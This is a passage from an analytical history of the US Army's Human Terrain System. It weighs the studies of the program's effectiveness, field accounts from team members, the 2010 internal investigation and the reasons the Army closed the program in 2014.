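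In 2009 the House Armed Services Committee forced the second study by telling the Secretary of Defense to get an independent assessment of HTS by March 2010. In its order, reproduced in Small Wars Journal's *HASC Assessment Of The Human Terrain System* (2009), the committee described the evidence of the program's benefits as anecdotal. Congress also held back tens of millions of dollars from the HTS budget, according to *Turnaround* (Green, 2015). The Center for Naval Analyses, a research center that mainly serves the Navy and the Marine Corps, did the assessment, and its report is dated November 2010.

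The naval analysts reportedly interviewed 19 of the 71 commanders whom HTS had supported. Of the 16 answers from their study in the tally, five called the teams very useful, eight said the usefulness varied, and three said the teams were not useful. This was the least favorable result of the four studies, and it came from the one that Congress had ordered. Commanders may have been franker with a more independent evaluator, but the numbers are small, and the teams may simply have been worse, since the interviews took place during the program's worst period of mismanagement.

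Few people read the report at the time. *Institutional Failure* (Davies, 2016) recounts that it appeared online for a few hours in February 2011, reportedly by mistake. Copies survive on other websites.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, finished a draft report in December 2011. The institute had by far the largest set of answers from commanders, 36 in all, and counted 26 successes, 9 partial successes and 1 team with no impact.

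The institute defined a success as a case in which the brigade "could not have been successful without the HTT efforts." Taken literally, the result would mean that more than two-thirds of these brigades succeeded, in a war that the United States was not obviously winning, and that they would have failed without a handful of civilians. No commander could have known what his brigade would have achieved without its team. Many of them probably just meant that they had thought highly of their teams.

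The institute's scale also had no grade for a team that did more harm than good. The lowest grade was no impact, and partial success meant that a team had done "more good than harm." But one brigade commander in Iraq told an Army investigator that his team was of little value and that its surveys had made local people anxious. USA Today published the complaint, and Davies quotes it.

For the fourth study, Lamb, Orton, Davies and Theodore Pikulsky interviewed more than 100 people, including team members, former managers, commanders and outside experts, to try to explain why some teams did so much better than others. They had no direct access to the program, but they sent drafts to their interviewees for correction. Of the 13 commanders in their tally, 8 called their teams effective, 4 gave mixed reviews and 1 called his team ineffective.

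| Study | Answers | Favorable | Mixed or partial | Not useful or no impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Point, 2008 | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Center for Naval Analyses, 2010 | 16 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses, 2011 | 36 | 26 | 9 | 1 |
| National Defense University, 2013 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| All four | 69 | 43 | 21 | 5 |

The bottom row is only a rough guide. "Varied usefulness" in one study is less favorable than "more good than harm" in another. Some commanders may appear in two studies, since all four drew on the same few dozen brigades. Most of the people interviewed led brigades, but others were staff officers or commanded units as small as a company.

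HTS also had its own assessment team. The team included NSI, a contractor that also advised the program manager and supported training, so NSI was helping to evaluate a program it had helped run.

### The 95 percent figure

After the Army closed HTS, *Army Shuts Down Human Terrain System*, an article on the military news website SOFREP, reported that 95 percent of surveyed commanders had found the program "actionable and useful." A former HTS social scientist helped its writer. Defenders of the program have often used the figure, but the article gave no source for it.

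The four studies do not produce the 95 percent figure. Counting every mixed or partial answer as a yes gives 35 of 36, or 97 percent, for the Institute for Defense Analyses, 92 percent for the National Defense University, and 81 percent for the Center for Naval Analyses. All four studies together give 64 of 69, or 93 percent, and no other way of combining them rounds to 95. The figure may be someone's loose estimate, or it may come from a survey not among the four.

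Whatever the exact origin of the 95 percent figure, any figure above 90 percent has to include the eight commanders who told the naval analysts that their teams' usefulness varied. If only the top grade in each study counts, the share drops to 43 of 69, or 62 percent, and to 31 percent in the naval analysts' study alone. Readers told that 95 percent of commanders found the program useful will not expect that a third of those commanders had reservations, though a defender can fairly say that a team with mixed results was still of some use.

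### Colonel Schweitzer's 60 to 70 percent

The program's most famous number was Schweitzer's estimate for his brigade in Khost. He told a House hearing in April 2008 that the brigade's kinetic operations, those that use force, had fallen by 60 to 70 percent within a year.

The New York Times and Harper's Magazine both reported Schweitzer's praise, and Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, cited the figure when he praised the program. Gates also said in a 2008 speech that the net effect of the teams was often "less violence across the board." This is a bigger claim than Schweitzer's because it includes violence by insurgents. Schweitzer's claim was about a brigade's kinetic operations, which a commander can cut by ordering fewer raids.

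David Price, the anthropologist from the association's commission, disputed the figure. Without the data critics had asked for, an outsider cannot check which operations Schweitzer counted, in which months, or what he compared them with.

Schweitzer had reasons for his opinion. His brigade did not know what to do with the team at first, but during Operation Maiwand in June 2007, he and his staff concluded that the team's work with residents before an operation led to less fighting and fewer American casualties.

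But other things could also have reduced the fighting during Operation Maiwand. About 800 Afghan soldiers and 200 Afghan police took part alongside 400 Americans, and the Afghan soldiers carried out the raids on suspected militants' houses. In at least one village, Americans also offered roads, a visit from a mobile clinic and a deep well. If Afghans took over some of the raids, the American brigade's own count would have fallen even if the total number of raids stayed the same. Schweitzer's figure doesn't separate the effect of the five-person Human Terrain Team from these other possible causes.

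The problem was worse in Iraq. The first teams there arrived in the summer of 2007, just after the United States had sent about 30,000 extra troops and while many Sunni tribes were turning against al-Qaeda. Violence fell steeply over the following year. Anyone who compared a brigade's area before and after its team arrived would have found a large improvement, but they would have found much the same improvement in areas without a team.

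### Why commanders were the easiest graders

Commanders had a higher opinion of the teams than almost anyone else who knew them. Researchers and overseers more often said the teams' performance varied, and Davies reports that team members judged their own teams "far more harshly" than their commanders did.

Lamb and colleagues explained the gap by looking at what commanders praised. They distinguished three levels of cultural knowledge. Cultural awareness means being able to describe a population accurately, including its religion and norms. Cultural understanding means knowing why people behave as they do. Cultural intelligence allows a commander to anticipate how people will react.

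Most commanders who gave specific reasons for praising their teams cited awareness. They said the teams taught soldiers basic dos and don'ts, helped new brigades get oriented faster, and retained knowledge when the old brigade went home. Fewer commanders credited their teams with understanding, and those who did had usually worked with one of a handful of outstanding teams. These commanders reported less friction with residents, better-aimed messages, and a clearer idea of who held power and why. Commanders rarely said their team could anticipate what the population would do.

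Much of the praise was for fairly basic help. American forces knew so little about the people around them that even a modest contribution stood out. This also explains why the same researchers found that most commanders valued their teams but still concluded that the teams "were unable to make a major contribution to the counterinsurgency effort." Each brigade got some help, but there were too few teams, and many spent their time gathering simple facts village by village. One brigade commander compared this to "using a squirt gun to fight a forest fire."

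Commanders had other reasons to rate their teams generously. Their superiors, including Petraeus and Gates, had publicly backed the program, and brigades did not pay for their teams. HTS cost $150 million a year for about 30 teams, or roughly $5 million per team, counting training and headquarters. A commander could honestly call his team useful even if he would rather have spent the $5 million on interpreters.

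The interviews are still useful. A commander knows whether he read the team's reports and whether he changed a plan because of them. Brian Price argues that brigade commanders' steady support suggests that HTS filled important gaps, and that seems right. Commanders are about the best witnesses available on these questions, but they are poorly placed to judge how many attacks there would have been without the team.

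### Sixteen answers from 71 commanders

Even as a measure of opinion, the interviews are incomplete. In the naval analysts' study, 13 of the 16 commanders in the tally found their teams at least somewhat useful, but HTS had supported 71 commanders, so the views of the other 55 are missing.

The favorable share among all 71 commanders could be anywhere from 18 percent (13 of 71), if all 55 would have called their teams useless, to 96 percent (68 of 71), if all 55 would have seen some use. By the same calculation, the share giving the top grade, "very useful," could be anywhere from 7 to 85 percent.

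These are extreme cases, and the truth is very likely somewhere between them. If the analysts had drawn the 16 names at random, the 13 favorable answers would give a much narrower estimate, from about 57 to 93 percent. But evaluators talk to commanders whom they can find and who agree to talk. A colonel who ignored his team might decline because he has nothing to say about it, while one who had a terrible team might be eager to complain. It is hard to guess which way this would bias the result.

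Selection also makes it hard to tell whether the teams reduced violence. Lamb and colleagues found that a team could do well only if its brigade's commander and staff were already committed to winning over the population. Those officers were the most likely to have held back on raids anyway. Even if someone had shown that brigades with successful teams used less force, the commanders might have been responsible for both the restraint and the teams' success.

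### Gentile against Davies

In August 2013 Colonel Gian Gentile, a prominent critic of counterinsurgency, called the teams ineffective in an essay on the website E-International Relations. He saw the program as another product of the belief that "militarized civilian action intellectuals" can help win wars. He also complained that the teams often consisted of anthropologists with graduate degrees who lacked detailed knowledge of Iraq or Afghanistan.

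Davies (2013), in *The Truth About Human Terrain Teams*, replied the next month that Gentile's charge of ineffectiveness was "entirely devoid of scholarly rigor." He wrote that a majority of commanders in each of the four interview studies valued their teams. Gentile had based his description of the teams on the online biography of one former member, out of many hundreds who had deployed. The naval analysts had reviewed members' qualifications and found very few anthropologists.

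They had also found very few members with regional degrees or experience, as Davies acknowledged in a footnote. So Gentile was right that the teams lacked regional expertise, though he was wrong about the anthropologists. Davies could reasonably reply that Gentile had not shown that this made teams ineffective, and could cite members who had changed a brigade's operations without being experts on Afghanistan.

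Davies clearly had better evidence than Gentile, but he overstated it. Most of the commanders in the naval analysts' study valued their teams only if we count "varied usefulness" as a favorable answer. Davies also wrote that "multiple studies have shown their value and effectiveness," but the studies had shown only that commanders believed the teams were valuable and effective. His own team concluded that the HTTs made no major contribution to the campaign, which is fairly close to Gentile's claim.

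Some critics overstated the case against HTS. In 2010 more than 700 anthropologists told the House of Representatives in a signed statement that there was "no evidence that HTS is effective." Commanders' testimony is evidence, even if it is poor evidence about violence. Paul Joseph, a sociologist at Tufts University, concluded that the HTS concept failed because it did not alter the strategy of the war, a standard that almost any five-person Army team would fail to meet.

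By 2016 Davies also wanted better evidence. He still defended the interviews but wrote that treating commanders as the only measure of performance was "limiting." He asked Congress to fund studies that would track the teams' effectiveness over time in Iraq, Afghanistan and Africa separately, and would also use evidence from command staffs and other units. A few months earlier, the foreword to Sims's history had noted "the absence of a strong empirical record of the program."

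### A test the Army could have run

All four studies used commanders' statements as their main measure. Finding out whether the teams reduced violence would have required comparing brigades with a team to similar brigades without one.

As HTS expanded, brigades that had teams could have been compared with brigades still waiting for them. Central Command asked for 26 teams in 2007, and the program could not supply them all at once, so some brigades had to wait. Another chance came in the fall of 2009, when HTS set out to go from 6 teams in Afghanistan to 22. The military already logged attacks by date and place, so the comparison could have used those records.

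The calculation is simple. Take the change in monthly attacks in areas whose brigade received a team, and subtract the change over the same months in areas whose brigade was still waiting:

effect = (after − before, with a team) − (after − before, still waiting)

Imagine that attacks fall from 100 a month to 60 in areas where a team has arrived, and to 70 in areas without one. A commander with a team sees 40 fewer attacks and may credit the team with the whole drop. But attacks would have fallen by 30 anyway, because of extra troops, a change of season or a local truce, so the team prevented 10 attacks a month.

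This comparison works only if attacks would have followed the same trend in both groups of areas without the teams. The trends might have differed if, for example, headquarters sent the first teams to the most violent places, where attacks could fall the most. The Army could have avoided this problem by drawing lots to decide which brigades got teams first. This would not have deprived anyone of a team, because some brigades had to wait in any case. If commanders had insisted that the worst areas come first, the Army could have drawn lots among areas with similar levels of violence. Evaluators could have tested Schweitzer's claim directly by counting civilian deaths and the brigades' own raids in the same way.

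The result would still have been rough. Suppose 13 brigades had teams, 13 were waiting for them, and the change in attacks typically differed between brigades by 40 percentage points, which is plausible in a war. The comparison would then have had a good chance of detecting an effect only if the teams cut attacks by about 44 percent or more. If the teams had reduced attacks by as much as Schweitzer said they reduced his operations, the comparison would very probably have detected it. A 10 percent cut would also have been valuable, but the comparison would most likely have missed it.

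## What team members saw in the field

The Army never ran such a comparison, so nobody knows how many attacks the teams prevented. But former team members can describe how particular research changed what a unit did, or why it had no effect.

### Whom Sims interviewed

Many of these accounts come from Sims, who conducted more than 20 interviews for his history of the program. He spoke to managers, military staff, a contractor and outside critics, but his core evidence comes from nine social scientists who had served on teams and since left the program.

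Sims picked his nine interviewees for variety. They had worked in both wars between 2008 and 2012, with American, British, Danish and Polish units, and had degrees in subjects from theology to geography. Picking people for variety is a sensible way to learn what kinds of things happened to team members, but it can't show how often they happened, because hundreds of people deployed and Sims did not choose his interviewees at random. He calls the three women among them "a statistically significant 33 percent," but the share of women in a group he picked himself can't be statistically significant.

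The nine were probably also better than the average team member. Sims describes them as eloquent and thoughtful and says that many had distinguished records, so people who did badly or went home early are likely missing. He acknowledges that he did not interview whole teams, so when a social scientist blames a team leader for a quarrel, readers don't get the leader's side. He also did not interview the Iraqis and Afghans the teams had questioned.

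### Four cases

An AF1 anthropologist whom reporters knew only as Tracy gave the advice that led to the job training for widows in Paktia, a province next to Khost. According to Newsweek, she was trying to explain why the Haqqani network, an insurgent group, was gaining strength there. To find out whether the training kept the widows' sons from fighting for pay, someone would have had to check whether they joined the insurgency less often than the sons of untrained widows. No one seems to have done this or counted how many women finished the training.

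*Army Enlists Anthropology in War Zones* (Rohde, 2007), a New York Times article, also describes how Tracy interpreted the beheading of a tribal elder in another district. The killing could have been simple intimidation, but Tracy concluded that the Taliban wanted to divide the Zadran, one of the most powerful tribes in southeastern Afghanistan. She advised Afghan and American officials to unite the tribe, which could then keep the Taliban out of the area. It is unknown whether they tried this or whether it worked.

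This is the weakest of the four cases. Tracy may well have been right, but one beheading could also reflect a private feud or a warning to anyone who helped the Americans. *More on anthropology in war* (2007), a blog post about Rohde's article, quotes Colonel Woods, an American officer, as saying the approach "works in helping you define the problems, not just the symptoms." He had no obvious way to check whether Tracy had defined this problem correctly.

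Davies recounts the other two cases, in which the American unit itself was causing the trouble. Soldiers in one Afghan district had been interfering with irrigation. A team member looked into who ran the system, traced a network of irrigation workers, and found that the district's economy depended on them. The team member advised the unit to leave the irrigation alone, and it did.

Elsewhere, residents believed that an American base was deliberately starving them. A team member studied the base's effect on the local economy and found that its purchases of materials were driving up prices. Davies doesn't record the exact advice, but he reports that in both cases the research changed procedures across the command and made operations more effective. He gives no measurements. The price of flour before and after the change would have been a simple one for the base.

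Even without measurements, the irrigation and base cases are more convincing than the widows case. If soldiers are damaging an irrigation system, it will almost certainly help if they stop. Job training for widows helps only if their sons were fighting for money, the training leads to paid work, and the insurgents can't find other recruits.

One of Sims's interviewees described a case with a more visible result. In 2010 a team in Ghazni province spent two days touring a district about half the size of Rhode Island and found a cracked dam. When the team asked a local businessman about the dam, it heard of serious floods in remote valleys that no American unit had visited. Some members drove there with the governor in unarmored civilian vehicles, and the team then arranged food aid with the World Food Program. This account comes from a single team member. The aid had little to do with defeating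 insurgents, but food is useful to flooded villages whether or not a theory of why men fight is correct.

### Two teams in Baghdad

*The Human Terrain System in Northeast Baghdad* (Pierce and Kerr, 2012) describes a team that took on much more than research. Peter Pierce led the team, IZ03, and Robert Kerr was its senior social scientist. Their brigade's area included Sadr City, the stronghold of the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia. In June 2008 a bomb killed the State Department official who advised the brigade on local government. The department never replaced him, so the team took over his job.

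The brigade had to work out how to hand local government back to the Iraqis before American forces left. The team found that the district and neighborhood councils had no control over the managers of local services, who answered instead to unelected officials in central Baghdad. It advised the brigade to step back so that the councils would deal with Iraqi officials directly. The brigade did so, although its officers feared losing control and the councils feared losing American support. To build trust, the team also arranged six dinners during Ramadan for officers, sheikhs, council members and Iraqi security forces.

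Pierce and Kerr believe this gave the councils more influence and brought lasting trust, but they were judging their own work and cite no Iraqi who agreed. They report that the team wrote 80 percent of the brigade's reports on civil engagement, which shows it was busy. They say it may not be known for at least a generation whether the team helped the handover succeed.

Pierce and Kerr considered tribal sheikhs influential even in Baghdad. Nicholas Krohley, whose team worked in the neighboring district of Tissa Nissan in the same year, concluded the opposite about his area. He told Sims that his brigade wanted to know why Tissa Nissan stayed violent while two other districts were fairly calm. His team first interviewed American soldiers, some of whom had been there for nearly two years, and then spoke briefly with residents in their homes and on the street.

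Krohley concluded that no one was in charge in Tissa Nissan. Saddam Hussein's government had killed or bought off community leaders, and sectarian violence had since driven many families from their homes. Those who remained stayed indoors and barely knew their neighbors, so militants could drive in, fire a few mortars and leave. The Army had told its units to find the local sheikh and work with him, but the district had no such sheikh. Krohley presented two papers arguing against the tribal approach, and his team warned that the Sons of Iraq, a program that paid local men to provide security, would probably fail there.

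The warning changed nothing because commanders above the brigade had already decided on the strategy. Krohley and the Pierce-Kerr team may both have been right about their own districts, but a brigade with only one team could not know whether another team would have advised it differently.

A team in Helmand had even less influence. In early 2010, coalition forces were preparing Operation Moshtarak, an offensive to retake the town of Marjah from the Taliban. A social scientist interviewed people in Lashkar Gah, the provincial capital, who supposedly knew Marjah's important figures. The report pointed out mistakes in the plan, but the officers found it too long and had already made their decisions. The social scientist had also learned that farmers would react badly, and summed up the staff's attitude as "we'll just figure it out as we go." The team then waited for a battalion to call for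 its help after the fighting, but the battalion never did.

### What held the teams back

All of Sims's interviewees who discussed interpreters said that research was only as good as the interpreter. Teams arrived after the brigade had deployed and often got the interpreters nobody else wanted. In Iraq, a Kurdish interpreter was so hostile to the Yezidis, a religious minority, that the team threw out the interviews he had translated. In southern Afghanistan, teams relied on young men from Kabul who were fluent in Dari but knew little Pashto, the local language. Some were clean-shaven teenagers whom village elders would not take seriously.

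Even a team with a good interpreter depended on the military for transport to interviews. Ted Callahan, an anthropologist with AF1, estimated that one hour of interviews took 10 to 12 hours of effort. Krohley rode with supply convoys, which could take all day to reach the right outpost. He also rode with convoys that searched for roadside bombs, and got out to talk to shopkeepers when the convoy stopped. Commanders were reluctant to give convoy seats to new teams before they had proved useful, which they could hardly do without leaving the base.

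Dependence on patrols also affected whom a team met. In March 2009 the social scientist Karl Slaikeu asked for a patrol to Pir Zadeh in southern Afghanistan because he wanted a village that could serve as a model of security and development. The Pulitzer Center (2009) described the village as the friendliest in the unit's area. It was a reasonable place to start, but success there would have been weak evidence about hostile villages.

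Team members were usually about to leave by the time they understood an area. One who served with the Marines in Afghanistan described a nine-month tour as "'I finally get it' and you're on the plane out of here." Tours were staggered to preserve knowledge, but reports went out of date quickly as people fled or moved, and new members often had to repeat earlier research.

Some teams also broke up over internal disputes. A colleague told Krohley that "the hardest part of HTS is HTS." One team in Iraq split after a quarrel, and half of it worked in Fallujah and half in Ramadi. Another lost both its social scientists after a dispute and had nobody left to design a study. Davies mentions a leader who took all the credit and a social scientist who treated colleagues as personal assistants.

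Even teams that got along spent so much time collecting simple facts that they had little left for analysis. Davies thought soldiers should collect those facts on patrol and teams should combine them. This makes sense because a brigade had far more soldiers than its team had members. Krohley's early interviews with soldiers worked much the same way. But a villager may tell a soldier even less than he would tell a civilian.

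### Consent and requests for targeting help

Krohley did many of his interviews while Iraqi police and American soldiers searched homes for illegal weapons. He had about ten minutes in each house and could speak to 30 or 40 people in a day. He never asked for names, and his colleagues identified people in their notes only by labels such as "Source Number 1." This protected the people interviewed from anyone who later read the notes, but it didn't make their consent free, because they were in no position to refuse an interview while their homes were being searched.

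At a Marine base in Iraq, a social scientist with no transport surveyed construction workers who were waiting for the military to record their biometric data. The workers could decline the survey, but they needed the Marines to let them in to work. In Bayji, north of Baghdad, a team member entered a small office and unfastened his holster in case of an attack. He realized too late that the officials in the room associated pistols with Saddam's secret police.

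Some team members knew that such conditions affected their data. Jennifer Clark's Marine escorts would not let her step more than a boot's length away. She put a heavy disclaimer on her report because she was sure most of the Iraqis had not been honest.

For a study in Helmand, Ryan Evans interviewed more than 30 residents of Babaji, an area that British forces had recently taken from the Taliban, to find out why the British campaign had worked. He concluded that residents' behavior depended mainly on who they thought was in control. If so, that belief may also have affected what they told Evans, who had arrived with the British.

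Team members gave conflicting accounts of their role in targeting. Krohley said that the military never asked his team for anything improper, but Davies reports that some commanders demanded help with targeting and that the teams refused. A social scientist with a special forces team said that its soldiers accepted a refusal without complaint. But Clark said there were "plenty of teams that went to the dark side." Another member admitted having "ended up doing a lot of intelligence" in Afghanistan, because ordinary questions often produced news of Taliban movements. This person quietly passed the news on, usually by putting the source in touch with an intelligence officer, and felt that staying silent would endanger American lives.

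Sims calls the fear that HTS was a secret intelligence operation "demonstrably false." That is too confident given what this person told him, and he admits that members may have been reluctant to confess to unethical work. Evans wrote in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Seven Deadly Sins of the Human Terrain System* that HTS was "absolutely an intelligence program" and should have said so from the start. He denied that his team took part in lethal targeting. Both of Evans's statements can be true because he used "intelligence" to mean any information gathered to inform decisions.

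### Three deaths and the killing of a prisoner

Three HTS social scientists died from attacks in the field. A roadside bomb hit Michael Bhatia's vehicle in Khost in May 2008, killing him and two soldiers. Bhatia had studied the tribes of eastern Afghanistan with AF1. The next month, the bombing of the Sadr City district council building killed Nicole Suveges, a member of Pierce and Kerr's team, along with American soldiers, Iraqis and the State Department adviser whose job the team took over.

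Paula Loyd was a 36-year-old Army veteran with a degree in anthropology. In November 2008 her team went to interview shoppers near a bazaar in Maiwand, a district of Kandahar province. Small Wars Journal recounts that the team was building a price index because Afghans had complained about the price of flour. It also wanted to know whether officials were demanding bribes from shopkeepers. Loyd was talking to a man named Abdul Salam when he threw fuel over her and set her on fire. She died of her burns in January 2009. According to Sims, she had doubted the quality of interviews done through an interpreter among armed soldiers.

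Don Ayala, a former Army Ranger on Loyd's team, helped catch Salam. When Ayala learned how badly Loyd was hurt, he shot Salam in the head while Salam was restrained. Ayala pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter in an American federal court and was sentenced to five years' probation and a $12,500 fine. Whatever Salam had done, killing him was a crime because he was a prisoner and no longer a threat. His death also meant that nobody could question him about why he attacked Loyd.

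Evans wrote that until at least late 2010, HTS gave recruits no practical training in using firearms or surviving combat. One former member first fired a rifle in Afghanistan, at a house thought to contain a sniper. The lack of training was negligent, though better training might not have saved Bhatia, Suveges or Loyd, whose work required them to travel on mined roads, sit in government buildings and stand close to strangers.

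### How common were these cases?

If Davies reports the irrigation case accurately, it shows that a team could change how a unit behaved. In that case, a team member found a harm that the unit was causing and had the power to stop.

Such cases are hard to count. One of Sims's nine social scientists admitted to doing a lot of intelligence work. Even if Sims had drawn the nine at random and all had answered honestly, the share of the program's social scientists who did a lot of it could be anywhere from under 1 percent to nearly half. Successes are just as hard to count, because people remember and repeat the stories in which their advice worked. Stories of advice that made things worse are much rarer, perhaps because it seldom happened, or perhaps because nobody went back to ask the villagers, who were best placed to notice.

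## Investigations, the closing of the program and what followed

HTS's time cards and budgets are easier to check than stories from the field. Nearly everyone who examined those records agreed that the program was badly run until at least 2010, but they disagreed about whether it recovered and why the Army closed it in 2014.

### The 2010 investigation

In March 2010 Lieutenant General David Valcourt, chief of staff of the Training and Doctrine Command, ordered an internal investigation of HTS. The investigators reported in May. The public learned their findings almost three years later, when USA Today obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act. Richard (2013), a member of a web forum for soldiers, reposted the newspaper's article in full under the title *Human Terrain System Effectiveness*.

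Much of the report concerned pay. Managers encouraged team members to claim as many hours as possible, and an 84-hour week, or 12 hours a day every day, became the norm. At that rate a team member earned $224,000 to $280,000 a year, while the Secretary of Defense earned $199,700. Team members also received six months of paid leave for nine months abroad. According to one sworn statement, an employee worked for an hour and a half and claimed 12 hours.

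The Army said it lacked the evidence to prove fraud, and neither the FBI nor the Pentagon's criminal investigators proved any. But *Army Leaders Warned About Issues With Social Scientists* (Vanden Brook, 2013) quoted a review of time cards from 2009 and 2010 that found no sign of "an auditable system." Without one, it would be very hard to show that someone had lied about a day's work in Kandahar, so the failure to prove fraud is weak evidence about how much there was.

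Davies defended some of the long hours, noting that the contracting companies disagreed about whether sleeping in the field, exercising or reading counted as work, and that 14-hour days were normal on a small base with little else to do. Other agencies had the same problem. Green pointed out that Justice Department employees in the war zones often claimed 16 hours a day, seven days a week. This makes HTS look less unusual, though no less wasteful. Both men accepted that some team members padded their time cards.

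One team leader swore that his team had conspired to get him fired because he refused to approve unlimited overtime. Green tells a similar story, in which a manager with no authority to fire anyone drove the leader out. Davies suspected that the leader was a man he had heard about in his own interviews, who had kept his team out of meetings and off missions until the brigade commander demanded his removal. HTS later sent that man to Afghanistan, where his next team wrote a 17-page complaint about him. If all three accounts concern the same person, he may have been both right about the overtime and a terrible leader.

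The investigators also confirmed sexual harassment among the contractors who recruited and trained the teams. The Army said one contract employee lost his job over it. In a separate case at Fort Leavenworth, the investigators found that a white soldier had called the personnel office a "ghetto," said he would hire no more Black soldiers for the training staff, and tried to intimidate people who might speak against him. An Army spokesman, Colonel Christopher Kubik, denied that there was evidence of racial discrimination but said the Army had disciplined the soldier, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

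Weak supervision of contractors caused many of these problems. According to Strategic Study India's *The Army Needs Anthropologists* (2015), the Army confirmed that HTS had hired unqualified people and that this had made many teams ineffective. Steve Fondacaro, the program manager, later said that more than a third of the researchers should not have been hired. He had some reason to blame BAE Systems, which did the recruiting, but he was also criticizing a program he ran.

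The government made the program's problems worse when it took over the payroll. In late 2008 the United States and Iraq agreed that American contractors in Iraq would come under Iraqi law. HTS feared arrests and decided to turn all 150 deployed team members into government employees by the end of May 2009. Green reports that more than a third of the deployed workforce quit. At the time, the finance section consisted of one timekeeper, a soldier who had never worked in civilian finance.

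When USA Today asked about these problems in 2013, Kubik replied that three outside assessments had been favorable. The newspaper found that the reviews he cited, including one Congress had ordered from the Center for Naval Analyses, did not mention the padded time sheets, the harassment or the racism. Nobody had given the reviewers the details of the internal report. Their praise may have been fair for what they examined, but it did not address the investigators' findings.

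### Did HTS recover?

By early 2010, Congress had withheld tens of millions of dollars from the program. In April, General Martin Dempsey, who led the Training and Doctrine Command, wrote that the government needed to oversee every phase of HTS, from recruiting to pay. In mid-June, the Army abolished the post of program manager and put Colonel Sharon Hamilton in charge as director. According to CounterPunch's *The Rise and Fall of the Human Terrain System*, Fondacaro and McFate resigned after the revelations. Green doesn't call their departures resignations, and writes that resistance to reform had brought matters to a breaking point.

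Green, who had managed personnel matters at HTS, argued in 2015 that the program then made a "remarkable turnaround." The new managers wrote rules for pay, travel and leave, and began checking time sheets. They required most employees to leave at the end of a tour and compete for their jobs if they wanted to return. HTS dismissed 18 people over five years, a high rate for the federal government. The share of recruits who dropped out of training fell by 61 percent between 2009 and 2013.

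Pay also fell sharply. A deployed team leader made around $400,000 a year in 2008 and around $200,000 in 2014, partly because the command had restricted overtime. Green saw no sign that the lower-paid employees were less capable. He thought the early salaries had attracted people who wanted to cash in and few serious academics. If he is right, HTS gained nothing by paying twice as much. He estimates that the program wasted hundreds of millions of dollars.

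Green's evidence about administration is good. The Army Audit Agency, which was outside HTS, found in 2014 that the program complied with regulations. Compliance doesn't show that the teams understood the villages they studied, however. For the quality of their work, Green relied on HTS's own 2014 surveys, in which almost all commanders approved of what they received. Commanders had always rated the program more favorably than others did, and Green admits that there are no verifiable figures from 2008 for comparison. The decline in dropouts is also ambiguous, because the program may have chosen better students or failed fewer of them.

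Green complained that critics missed the program's recovery, but he acknowledged that this was partly because HTS became less open to reporters after 2010. The reduced access also makes his account hard to confirm now.

The Army also defended the program in public. In a letter to Duncan Hunter, a Republican congressman who wanted the program closed, Army Secretary John McHugh conceded only early "command, training and personnel challenges" (Vanden Brook, 2013, *Army Defends Battlefield Social Science Program*). The Army's own investigators had found problems more serious than this wording suggests.

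### A quiet closing

HTS spent $159 million in 2010, its most expensive year, and had a budget of $135 million in fiscal year 2012. By February 2013 it had 79 specialists in Afghanistan, and its managers were looking for work for the program elsewhere. They promoted "Phase Zero," in which small teams would study a population before any war started. An Army reserve officer compared HTS staff to surplus armored vehicles, "mostly looking for customers." According to CounterPunch, no command wanted to pay for HTS beyond fiscal year 2014.

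The teams stopped work in Afghanistan in September 2014, and the program ended on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year. The Army made no announcement. Roberto González, the anthropologist who had called HTS a propaganda tool, noticed that its website was no longer being updated and that nobody answered the phone at its headquarters. He wrote to the Training and Doctrine Command in June 2015 and got a two-line email confirming that HTS had ended almost nine months earlier. CounterPunch published his account on 29 June.

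USA Today reported the story within hours. Vanden Brook (2015), in *Army Kills Controversial Social Science Program*, reported that the program cost at least $726 million from 2007 to 2014. Green's figure of almost $800 million also includes 2006, the program's first year, but that year's $20 million would not account for the whole difference. According to CounterPunch's *Remaking the Human Terrain* (2015), former employees protested in a flurry of articles that the Army had thrown away an indispensable tool.

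### Why the Army closed it

The Army explained the closing in a statement, quoted by Inside Higher Ed, that "there was no longer a requirement for HTS teams in theater." This explanation fits the dates well. The teams left Iraq in 2011, the same year as American troops, and left Afghanistan a few months before the combat mission there ended. War funding had paid for the teams, so their money was bound to shrink as the wars wound down. Even González (2017), in *Ethnographic Intelligence*, lists the withdrawal of combat troops and the waning popularity of counterinsurgency among the causes.

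The withdrawal explains why the teams came home, but not why the Army didn't keep at least a few of them ready. The Army keeps tanks and artillery between wars, and HTS had been a permanent program since 2010.

Many articles about the closing blamed corruption and mismanagement. Davies objected that nobody had produced any evidence for this, and the timing supports him. In the year of the damning investigation, HTS spent more than ever and became permanent, and its teams stayed in the field for four more years. The Army also probably did not close HTS in disgust, since it and Congress were still considering a revival afterward. The defense act for fiscal year 2015 allowed the Army to try out HTS with Pacific Command until September 2016. In March 2015 General Ray Odierno, the Army's chief of staff, listed this trial among the things he would pay for if Congress gave him more money.

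Still, Davies dismissed mismanagement too completely. He himself cites Gary Phillips, a senior intelligence adviser at the Training and Doctrine Command who had helped manage HTS. Phillips said that the command should never again send social scientists to a battlefield because it lacked the administrative support to manage them. Mismanagement may not have ended HTS, but it evidently affected what the Army was willing to try next.

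Ethical opposition probably had little direct effect. The American Anthropological Association condemned HTS in October 2007, but the program grew for several years afterward. The dispute made recruiting harder. Ryan Evans, the former team member who interviewed farmers in Helmand, thought HTS was partly to blame for the dispute. He wrote for the Foreign Policy Research Institute that HTS "was not an anthropological effort and never should have been called one."

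González thought HTS was "a bad idea that was badly mismanaged." In his view, contractors cannot supply cultural knowledge as a service, and soldiers cannot learn it from a manual. He may be right, but that can't be why the Army closed the program, because Army leaders never agreed with him. McHugh was still praising the program's information in 2015.

The remaining explanation is the Army's lack of interest in the subject. Davies argued that the Army wanted to return to preparing for conventional war and had no lasting place for a large unit that studied civilians. The Army was also downgrading or closing offices that collected the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. World Politics Review's *Pentagon's Decision to Cut Human Terrain System Short-Sighted* points out that HTS had few supporters elsewhere. The program created few jobs in congressional districts and bought no expensive weapons,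 so neither politicians nor lobbyists fought for it.

González added that by 2014 many Pentagon planners preferred phone records, drone cameras and predictive models to "human social scientists with dubious credentials." He cited no budget decision that moved money from HTS to such systems, so his account is better evidence that preferences changed than that this change caused HTS to close.

Most likely, the withdrawal ended the teams' work, and weak support inside the Army kept them from getting more. Odierno's list also fits this explanation, since he was willing to bring HTS back but not to cut anything already in his budget to pay for it.

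### Connable's alternative

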